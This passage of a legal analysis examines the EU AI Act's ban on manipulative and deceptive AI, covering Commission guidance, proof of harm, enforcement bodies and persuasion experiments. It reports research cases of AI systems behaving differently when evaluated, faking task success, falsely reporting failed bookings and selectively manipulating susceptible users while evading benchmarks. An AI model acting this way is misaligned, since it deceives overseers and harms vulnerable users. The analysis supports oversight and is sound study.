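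The final recital deals with this by attaching the words about awareness to "manipulative or deceptive techniques". Some commentators still apply those words to subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the ban covers people who are aware that the techniques are subliminal but can't resist their effect. Denemark treats the whole passage, including the part about manipulation and deception, as a definition of subliminal techniques. Both readings fit the 2022 draft better than the final text.

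The phrase "beyond a person's consciousness" therefore applies only to subliminal techniques. A company accused of manipulation or deception can't defend itself just by showing that users knew what was happening. The phrase matters less than it did in 2021, because a regulator who can't prove unawareness may be able to argue that the technique was manipulative. The subliminal category would be most useful where a hidden stimulus contained nothing false and the regulator couldn't show that any person or system was pursuing a manipulative aim.

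It is much less clear what it means to be unable to resist. If the donor could have cancelled despite feeling guilty, they were strictly speaking able to resist. Very few sentences are irresistible in that sense, so a regulator who applied the words literally would hardly ever find a breach. The European Commission repeats the phrase in the Guidelines without giving a test for it. It is probably sensible to ask how much harder the technique made it to decide freely, but that is already part of the condition on material distortion.

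### Purposes that nobody had

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones "designed or objectively aim[ing]" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The Commission's examples include background sound or imagery that makes users more anxious, and a system that uses someone's personal data to write messages highly persuasive to them. Either is banned only if it leads to significant harm.

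In paragraph 69, the Commission states that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, even though the word "purposefully" suggests intent. A system might learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because people rate it more highly during training when it uses them. For the first possibility, the Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which finds that different notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

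For example, a gym might train a chatbot to handle members who are thinking of leaving, and reward it whenever someone renews. Early on, the chatbot tries many kinds of reply, including a few that mention that the member's workout partner will be disappointed. Members who get these replies renew slightly more often, so training makes the replies more common. After enough rounds, the chatbot may use them mainly on members who have mentioned a partner and seem undecided. Nobody at the gym asked for guilt trips, and the manager may not know the chatbot is using them.

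Franklin and colleagues propose a way to attribute intent to such a system without assuming that it thinks like a person. Under their test, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise when the outcome occurs, predicts that its action will lead to the outcome, and benefits from it. For a trained chatbot, the benefit is a higher reward. An investigator could look for some of this in the gym's records by checking whether the chatbot used guilt trips more often on the members they worked on. A chatbot that mentioned training partners at random would not show this pattern.

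This reading achieves much of what Zhong and colleagues wanted when they proposed deleting "purposefully", but it is somewhat strained. The Commission keeps the word but attributes the purpose to the system, noting that the Act's definition of AI allows for systems with implicit objectives. A company could reply that the legislators had a chance to remove "purposefully" and left it in, so a human being must have had the purpose. The rest of the Act's sentence weakens that reply, since the distortion can be an objective *or* an effect. But that phrase concerns what the technique does to behaviour, while "purposefully" concerns the technique itself, so the Court of Justice could require purpose for the technique and not for the distortion.

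The Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This condition is odd in a definition, because whether the gym's chatbot says something incidentally should depend on how it came to say it, not on what precautions the gym took. The condition makes more sense as a way to allocate responsibility, because it gives companies a reason to look for manipulative patterns they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

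### Deception and ordinary mistakes

Zhong and colleagues use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's distinction between manipulation, which interferes with how a person reasons, and deception, which feeds false information into reasoning that may otherwise be sound. The gym's chatbot manipulates a member if it makes them feel guilty about a partner who really would be disappointed, and it also deceives them if it invents the disappointment.

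The European Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their autonomy. The Commission doesn't read the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) as applying to deception, although the grammar would allow it. As with manipulation, a system can learn to deceive without anyone wanting it to. Franklin and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was trained with human feedback to pick up a ball. It learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have succeeded.

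One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes afterwards. It deceives the evaluator, who may never be harmed, but the ban also covers harm to "another person". If the evaluator approves a system they would otherwise have rejected, and it seriously injures a user, the approval could count as the distorted decision and the injury as the significant harm.

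Language models also hallucinate, producing false statements that serve no apparent strategy, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. Because these can mislead users, they could fall within a definition that includes deceptive effects. The Commission therefore makes an exception, though a more cautious one than summaries suggest. It writes that a system which "incidentally" presents false information "may not" count as using deceptive techniques. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in suitable safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections.

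The last condition could be difficult for the makers of general chatbots, because people ask these systems about their symptoms whether or not the company advertises them for that. On one reading, a general chatbot is not a medical product, so a warning and some safeguards are enough, and most hallucinations are outside the ban. On another, answering health questions every day amounts to deployment in a sensitive context, and the company can't rely on this exception. The first reading is more natural, but it becomes less convincing once a company promotes its chatbot as a source of health advice.

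Telling users that they are dealing with AI is also only a partial defence, because someone can know that a machine wrote a sentence and still believe a false claim in it. The Act separately requires companies to label deepfakes and to design chatbots so that people know they are not talking to a human. The Commission says such labels reduce the risk of deception, but notes that a labelled deepfake or chatbot could still deceive people badly enough to come under the ban.

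### Where persuasion ends

The Act does not prohibit lawful persuasion. In paragraphs 127 to 130, the European Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by openness. Manipulation uses, "in most cases", covert techniques that lead people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. Persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information and helps them evaluate it.

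The Commission also considers who benefits, since manipulation often serves the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion benefits both. This is only a rough guide. A seller always hopes to gain from a sale, and a customer who buys a poor product after reading an honest description has not been manipulated. A chatbot that tricked someone into seeing a dentist would still be manipulating them, even if the visit did them good.

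Two examples show how the Commission combines the two criteria. A company that analyses its customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is persuading them, but one that secretly infers when customers are most likely to buy, and offers them higher prices at that moment, is manipulating them. Both companies could use the same technology. The second company's customers can see the price and refuse it, but they don't know why it has gone up.

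Consent can make even a narrowly subliminal technique acceptable. The Commission's example is a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language and is open about doing so. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar tutoring experiment that flashed the right answer for 33 milliseconds between two masking images. Learners shown these flashes did better than those shown misleading flashes or none. A language student who agreed to something similar wouldn't notice each flash, but would know about the technique and have chosen it for their own purposes. The system would still use a subliminal technique under Article 5(1)(a), so its maker would have to rely on the student's informed choice to show that it didn't distort their behaviour.

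The Commission expects persuasion to come with an explanation of "the AI system's objectives and functioning". No developer can fully explain how a language model functions, so no chatbot can meet this requirement if it means a complete explanation. It would be more practical to require the facts that a reasonable user would want before trusting the advice, such as what the company trained the system to achieve, what information the system has about the user and who is paying. For example, if a recruitment agency had paid for a chatbot that moves people into new jobs, users would want to know. The company could disclose the payment without understanding why telling someone they wouldn't be happy standing still persuades them.

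## Proving distortion and harm under the EU AI Act, and who enforces it

To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority that has shown a chatbot to be manipulative must also satisfy the conditions on material distortion, significant harm and causation. The FCC and ACMA never had to prove anything like this, and the parents who sued Judas Priest tried and failed.

### Objective or effect

An authority can rely on either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. As an example of an objective, the European Commission describes a chatbot designed to flash brief visual cues, or to exploit users' emotional dependency, so that advertisements push them into very harmful financial decisions. The objective may belong to the company that developed the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself. It doesn't have to match the purpose for which the company offers the product,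 since a company wouldn't list manipulation in the instructions for use.

Even if an internal document proves that a company aimed to distort people's behaviour, an authority applying the AI Act must still show that the distorted behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Suppose a lender's app flashes "borrow more" for a sixtieth of a second and nobody borrows more. The lender had the objective, but a message that doesn't work is unlikely to harm anyone. The authority therefore has to consider whether hidden messages work, whereas the FCC could condemn them "whether effective or not".

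To illustrate an effect, the Commission describes a well-being chatbot that its provider meant to keep people healthy. The provider breaks the law despite its good intentions if the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and it is reasonable to expect that some will follow the advice and have a heart attack. According to the Commission, the effects need not have fully materialised if they are likely, judging by scientific knowledge and how the system is known to influence people in real life.

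This reading favours the authority. In Article 5(1)(a), the words "reasonably likely" describe the harm, but the technique must work by "causing" people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A company could therefore argue that somebody must actually have taken such a decision. The Commission answers that the ban should be consistent with EU consumer law, where a likely distortion is enough. But the consumer legislation expressly covers practices that are likely to distort behaviour, so the legislators could have used the same wording in the AI Act and arguably chose not to.

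The Commission requires a substantial reduction in people's ability to make an informed decision, so small influences don't count. It says that making an informed decision involves understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. If everyone had to understand that last point, hardly any decision made after talking with a chatbot would be informed. An authority would have a stronger case if it concentrated on ordinary facts, such as whether borrowers knew what a loan would cost.

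### The average consumer and the Compass Banca ruling

The idea of material distortion comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or pressuring them aggressively. Under the Directive, an authority has to show that a practice was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". It doesn't have to prove that any consumer behaved differently, or that a certain percentage of real consumers fell for the practice. Courts use their own judgement about how this imagined consumer would typically react.

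A dispute over loans in Italy tested how rational this imagined person is supposed to be. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe how the bank Compass Banca gave borrowers an insurance contract to sign at the same time as their loan. The insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority argued that presenting the two together made them look like one inseparable offer, and wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered that disproportionate and offered other commitments. The authority rejected them and, in 2019, fined the bank €4.7 million.

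The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the average consumer should still be the perfectly rational person of economic theory. In November 2024, the Court of Justice said that the average consumer had never been perfectly rational, and accepted that cognitive biases can impair their decisions. But it also required it to be "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances, so the mere risk of a bias isn't enough. Hinrichs and De Hert think this threshold is rather high and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

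The Guidelines, which appeared less than three months after the judgment, cite it in a footnote for the point about biases and leave out the point about proof. An authority investigating a chatbot should take note of both. It could not simply observe that the chatbot described a loan as a way to avoid losing a discount, that people dislike losses, and that the chatbot must therefore have distorted their decisions. It would need evidence about this chatbot and the people who used it. (The ruling interprets the Directive, so it applies to the AI Act only by analogy, but the Commission itself recommends the analogy.)

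The European Commission starts with an AI system's effect on the average member of the group it targets. If this is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, an authority may instead examine the system's effect on specific individuals. This goes further than consumer law, because under the Directive a practice that distorts the behaviour only of people less careful than average is generally not unfair. The Commission justifies the difference by the wording of Article 5(1)(a), which protects "a person or a group of persons".

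### Harm, and a chatbot that helps people stop smoking

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission recommends judging whether it is significant by how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it adds to other harm, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Bruises would normally be too minor. Psychological harm is harder to assess because it may build up slowly and go unnoticed for a long time.

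The Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot shows the effect of this condition most clearly. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and get them to give up smoking. Users who follow its advice suffer some physical discomfort and stress. The Commission places the chatbot outside the ban because it is not likely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort is temporary and the long-term benefits outweigh it.

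Nobody disputes that the techniques in this example are subliminal or that they change what people do. The example doesn't mention consent, although the Commission relies on consent when it discusses the language-learning system. A British broadcaster that used the same techniques to discourage smoking would probably break Ofcom's rule, which has no exception for beneficial messages. The Commission's conclusion won't satisfy anyone who objects to hidden influence because it bypasses a person's judgement, since loss of autonomy isn't in itself a significant harm under Article 5(1)(a).

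The Commission also didn't need to weigh a few weeks of irritability against the benefits, because harm that slight and temporary isn't significant. Once benefits can outweigh harm, a company might make the same argument about something worse, such as a chatbot that helps 10,000 people stop smoking but leads one user with a history of depression to a serious breakdown. The Commission's example doesn't settle whether the successes would excuse the breakdown, but such an excuse would be hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which protects "that person, another person or group of persons".

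Companies are not responsible for harm from causes they couldn't reasonably foresee or control. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of personal events unrelated to the system. This resembles the Judas Priest judge's list of other explanations, but the defence is less useful to a chatbot company than to a band, because a company with a million users can be confident that some of them are depressed, even if it doesn't know which. The Commission also asks whether the provider took suitable precautions, so a company that had never looked into the risk would have a weak defence.

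The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the effect on each person should always be significant. So a chatbot that tricked a million people out of €2 each would probably not breach Article 5(1)(a). It could still breach the 2005 Directive, which does not require significant harm.

### A loan offered by two chatbots

Suppose an authority suspects that a lender's chatbot manipulates people into taking a costly loan. The authority randomly assigns some users to the suspect chatbot and others to a neutral version that describes the same loan. In the neutral group, 10% of users take the loan, compared with 16% in the group using the suspect chatbot.

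With about 490 users in each group, a test would find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time if the true rates were 10% and 16%. If there were no true difference, it would wrongly report one about 5% of the time. Even if the observed rates were 10% and 16%, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The authority could narrow that range by testing more people.

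The gap would show that the chatbot led more people to borrow, but not that it distorted their decisions. The suspect version may simply have explained the loan better, so that more people found it suited them. The authority could check this by asking everyone afterwards what the loan would cost. If borrowers in the suspect group gave much less accurate answers, the authority would have evidence that the chatbot had impaired their ability to make an informed decision. A third group could see an honest but enthusiastic description of the loan, which would help separate manipulation from lawful persuasion.

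Suppose one borrower from the suspect group wants compensation. Of every 100 people who used the suspect chatbot, 16 took the loan, and about 10 would have taken it anyway. If the chatbot turned nobody away from the loan, it caused about 6 of every 16 loans, or 37.5%. A court that knew nothing else about the borrower would have to conclude that the chatbot probably did not cause this loan. It would have to conclude the same about every other borrower, even though the chatbot certainly caused some of the loans.

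With a neutral rate of 10%, the suspect chatbot would have to push the rate above 20% before it was more likely than not to have caused a typical borrower's loan. This assumes that it turned nobody away. Suppose instead that, out of every 100 users, its pressure put off 4 who would otherwise have borrowed. To reach 16 loans, it must then have caused 10 of them, or 62.5%. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each person uses only one version, so the two rates show only that the chatbot caused at least 37.5% of the loans.

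Evidence about the individual could change the answer. A borrower who had told the chatbot that they didn't want more debt was presumably less likely than others to borrow anyway, so the chatbot is more likely to have caused their loan. But the problem mainly affects people seeking compensation. Article 5(1)(a) covers distortion of a group's behaviour, and the European Commission asks only for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, so an authority could rely on the difference between the groups without identifying any individual victim. It would still have to show that the loan was costly enough to be a significant harm.

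### Chatbots that manipulate only susceptible users

The loan example assumes that the suspect chatbot treats everyone in much the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can produce a chatbot that treats users differently. They took a small language model that already had safety training and let it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it over several rounds on the ratings these simulated users gave its replies.

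In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems such as substance abuse with a therapy chatbot. At first every user gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and it soon learned to do so. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users gave better ratings to sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

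Williams and colleagues found that standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models' scores did not differ from those of the original model. Even when ordinary safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the benchmark scores.

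The researchers also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. Without the filter, a travel-booking chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

No real people took part, so the experiment can't establish how often this happens in commercial products. The models were also small and are now old, although the researchers found similar behaviour in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. They answer doubts about realism by arguing that a small minority of real users who reward bad advice would be enough, which seems a modest assumption. The gym's chatbot in the previous section was hypothetical, but the experiment suggests that a chatbot can learn to manipulate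 certain users, as that one learned to guilt-trip certain members.

An audit based on average users could easily miss such a system. Suppose that 2% of the lender's users are susceptible, and that the chatbot raises their chance of taking the loan from 10% to 60% without affecting anyone else. The overall rate would rise only from 10% to 11%. The authority would need nearly 15,000 users in each group to detect this reliably. A group of 490 would include only about ten susceptible people.

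If the authority knew who was susceptible, about 20 such people in each group would usually be enough. These people would also have much stronger individual cases, which the average hides. Again assuming that the chatbot turns nobody away, it caused five of every six loans that susceptible users took, so each of them could say that it probably caused theirs.

The Commission allows authorities to look at specific individuals in cases like this. An authority could also treat the susceptible users as the targeted group and ask how its average member would react. Either way, it must first find the susceptible users. Williams and colleagues point out that the most promising check is examining the model's replies to conversations like those in its training, and normally only the developer has those conversations.

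### Evidence an authority could demand

The developer's records would therefore be central to most cases. Five kinds seem especially useful.

| Evidence | What it could help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot | The company's objective | A chatbot can learn a technique that no instruction mentions |
| Training objectives | Which behaviour the company rewarded | An innocent-looking reward, such as user ratings, can still teach manipulation |
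| A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions | The effect on people's decisions | The company may have measured sales but not understanding or harm |
| Conversation logs | What the chatbot told certain users, and whether it treated others differently | They don't show what a user would otherwise have done |
| Controlled re-runs of a conversation | Whether changing one fact about the user changes the reply | They show how the chatbot behaves, not how people react |

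The A/B tests could be the most valuable evidence. A lender might already have compared two versions of its chatbot on tens of thousands of customers to see which sold more loans. The authority would then have most of the loan experiment without running it. Because the lender assigned customers at random, it would find it hard to blame the difference in sales on their circumstances.

Re-running conversations with small changes to the user would be the best way to look for selective treatment. Williams and colleagues tested their model on two users who differed only in a few character traits, and it encouraged one and cautioned the other. An authority could do the same with a commercial chatbot, repeating each conversation many times because the replies vary. The authority would need the version that was in use at the time, which the company may have replaced.

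Records of a model's own reasoning would be less reliable. When the researchers let their therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice on the grounds of the user's well-being. An investigator who took it at face value would conclude that the advice was meant to help the user.

National authorities can request documents and evaluate AI systems (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). The EU's AI Office now has equivalent powers over the systems it supervises. It can carry out remote or on-site inspections (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). These powers suit the problem much better than any the FCC had, but authorities can't use them to obtain records that a company never kept.

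### Fines, complaints and the division of enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives a lower ceiling of €15 million or 3%, which applies to the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task.

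Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain, whether or not they are a victim. This suits a ban on hidden influence because victims may never realise what happened to them. Researchers, consumer groups or competitors might notice a pattern that no single user could see. People who work with AI companies can also report violations securely through an AI Office tool, and they are more likely than users to know what a company trained its chatbot to do.

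At first, national market surveillance authorities were to enforce the ban, except against systems used by the EU's own institutions. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, but many were slow. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

An amendment to the AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, then moved much of the enforcement to the EU's AI Office. It also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and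 search engines.

The AI Office would handle a complaint about OpenAI's ChatGPT because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models. If a small lender built its chatbot on an unrelated company's model, a national authority would normally handle the complaint. Certain systems in areas such as law enforcement and finance are exceptions, so a bank's chatbot could remain with a national authority even where the AI Office would otherwise be responsible. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems used by EU institutions.

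This arrangement makes sense for the largest chatbots, because one office can obtain the model, training records and conversation logs from one company. It works less well for the small lender. The national authority can ask the lender for its system prompt and logs, but the lender probably knows little about how the other company trained the model. If the manipulation came from that training, the authority would need help from the developer or the AI Office.

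The AI Office will also have time to build a case. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules of October 2026 that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in total. Staffing may limit the AI Office more than time. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and manipulation is only one of the issues these staff cover.

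### No known case so far

The ban has applied since February 2025, but its enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No case under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early December, though an authority could be investigating one confidentially.

The AI Office's first known steps concerned other parts of the Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked into other organisations. The questions covered security,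 external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

Four months is a short time, and the AI Office has said it prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The lack of cases is therefore little evidence of whether anyone can prove a breach. Without cases, no court has yet decided how much impairment is appreciable or how costly a loan must be.

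The AI Office can also ask developers of the most advanced general-purpose models what they have done about manipulation, without first finding a technique, a distorted decision and a victim. These developers must address the risk of large-scale harm from their models, and the Commission includes harmful manipulation among these risks. The maximum fine is lower than for breaking the ban on manipulative AI, but the evidence should be much easier to get.

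### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law may soon provide another route. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the 2005 Directive and apply directly in every member state. It would ban designing or operating online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban would apply to every business with an online interface, presumably including a shop or lender that serves customers through a chatbot.

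The proposed ban does not require significant harm. The chatbot that tricked a million people out of €2 each could breach it if the interface was likely to deceive or manipulate them. The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It could also add to a list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. For a listed design, an authority would have to prove only that a company had used it. Such a rule would be close to the conduct bans in broadcasting law.

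Part of the proposal concerns people like the susceptible 2%. It would recognise that a misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement can make them vulnerable, as can age, disability or credulity. Someone who had just lost their job might qualify. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising omits a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured.

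Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision. This could matter for a chatbot that manipulates people into staying in a conversation without selling them anything. They also say that whether the proposal protects consumers well enough in relation to AI agents still needs careful consideration.

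The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the new rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Until then, the 2005 Directive can still be used against manipulative chatbots run by businesses, even when each user's loss is too small to meet the AI Act's harm condition.

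## Experiments with AI writing assistants and persuasive chatbots

No public case has yet tested Article 5(1)(a) on a chatbot, so the best evidence of how AI-written text affects people comes from experiments. Researchers have given people writing assistants with a hidden slant, made chatbots argue for political positions and, in one notorious case, secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit. The people in these experiments could read every word, but they didn't know which side an assistant favoured, whether a chatbot's claims were true, or who had written a comment.

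### Writing assistants with a slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested a continuation in grey text whenever they paused for about 1.5 seconds. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

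The researchers secretly instructed the model to explain why social media is good for society when it assisted one group of writers, and why it is bad when it assisted another. They had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow any opinion the writer had already expressed.

Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished fastest expressed the assistant's view most often, but a clear difference remained among people who spent four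 to six minutes on the task.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. This is a small effect (d = 0.22). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had used the assistant would have the more favourable opinion about 56 times in 100. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction.

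Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of users who probably already agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed with it. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought it had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed them to it. This is the experiment's main weakness. Some of the same researchers dealt with it in a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. That study had 2,582 participants (The Asia Business Daily, *When Using AI Writing Tools, User Attitudes Tend to Align*), and its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). *AI autocomplete suggestions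 covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which the assistant's users moved away from their earlier opinions while the control group did not. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* puts the shift at almost half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that about three-quarters of users found the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

### What writers saw on the replay

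In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions that people are free to ignore could change their opinions. They had 19 people write with a slanted AI assistant and then watch a replay of the session. An interviewer paused the replay at each important moment and asked participants what they had been thinking or planning to write.

Many writers said the suggestion arrived before they had finished a thought of their own. They stopped working out what they believed and started deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is a much easier test for a sentence to pass. One person had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant that favoured social media and used the essay to argue against its view, so the assistant still influenced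 the choice of subject.

The participants still felt in control. One cited the suggestions they had turned down as evidence that the assistant hadn't influenced them. The mistake is understandable, because users could refuse any sentence. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered, much as people in the search engine experiment could read every result but hadn't chosen the order.

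Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, which broadly matched the topics the assistants suggested. Because these sessions come from the same experiment, the analysis helps explain its result but can't confirm it independently.

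### Whether a warning helps

In the *Science Advances* study, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant might be biased and told others afterwards that it had been. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American*.

Warnings have worked better in other experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of an AI system that made systematic errors. People who had been warned copied the errors less. In one experiment, though, the warning only made people less likely to repeat the errors later on their own, and didn't stop them from following bad advice while they were receiving it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive to people with misconceptions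 about economics when they perceived it as politically biased.

Perhaps the difference is that people can recognise a wrong classification as wrong, and can discount the claims of a chatbot that argues with them. A slanted writing assistant may suggest only true sentences. To correct for the slant, users would have to think of the true sentences it left out, and a general warning doesn't identify those sentences.

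Recital 29 covers manipulative techniques that people know about but can't resist. A company that displayed "suggestions may be biased" under its text box would therefore have a weak defence if the ban's other conditions, including harm, were met.

### Chatbots that argue openly

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports much larger experiments. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

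The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers varied several things to find out what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
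|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind, then used its predictions to choose among replies. This method comes close to the repeated testing of messages that Bermúdez and colleagues had in mind when they proposed the broad definition. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An authority that found such a system in a company's records would have excellent evidence that the company meant to influence people,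 but would still have to show that the influence impaired their decisions.

The small effect of personalisation is more surprising, because several of the European Commission's examples involve messages that exploit personal data. But the effect is an average, so there could easily be a small group of more susceptible people, like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

The number of factual claims a model made in a conversation mattered most to how persuasive it was, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Strategies that psychologists might have expected to do better, such as telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than giving information.

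Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were broadly accurate. But the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinion by about 16 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This could complicate a case about deception, because a company could say it had trained its chatbot to persuade and the errors were incidental. But the Commission's exception for incidental falsehoods is least likely to apply in sensitive contexts, which the Commission says include elections. The company's argument would be weaker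 still if it knew that training for persuasion made the chatbot less accurate.

### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of a reply

Newer models can be more persuasive than people who are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked with an AI system or another person. The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

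A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI systems write replies of roughly human length and wait about as long as a debater before sending them, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

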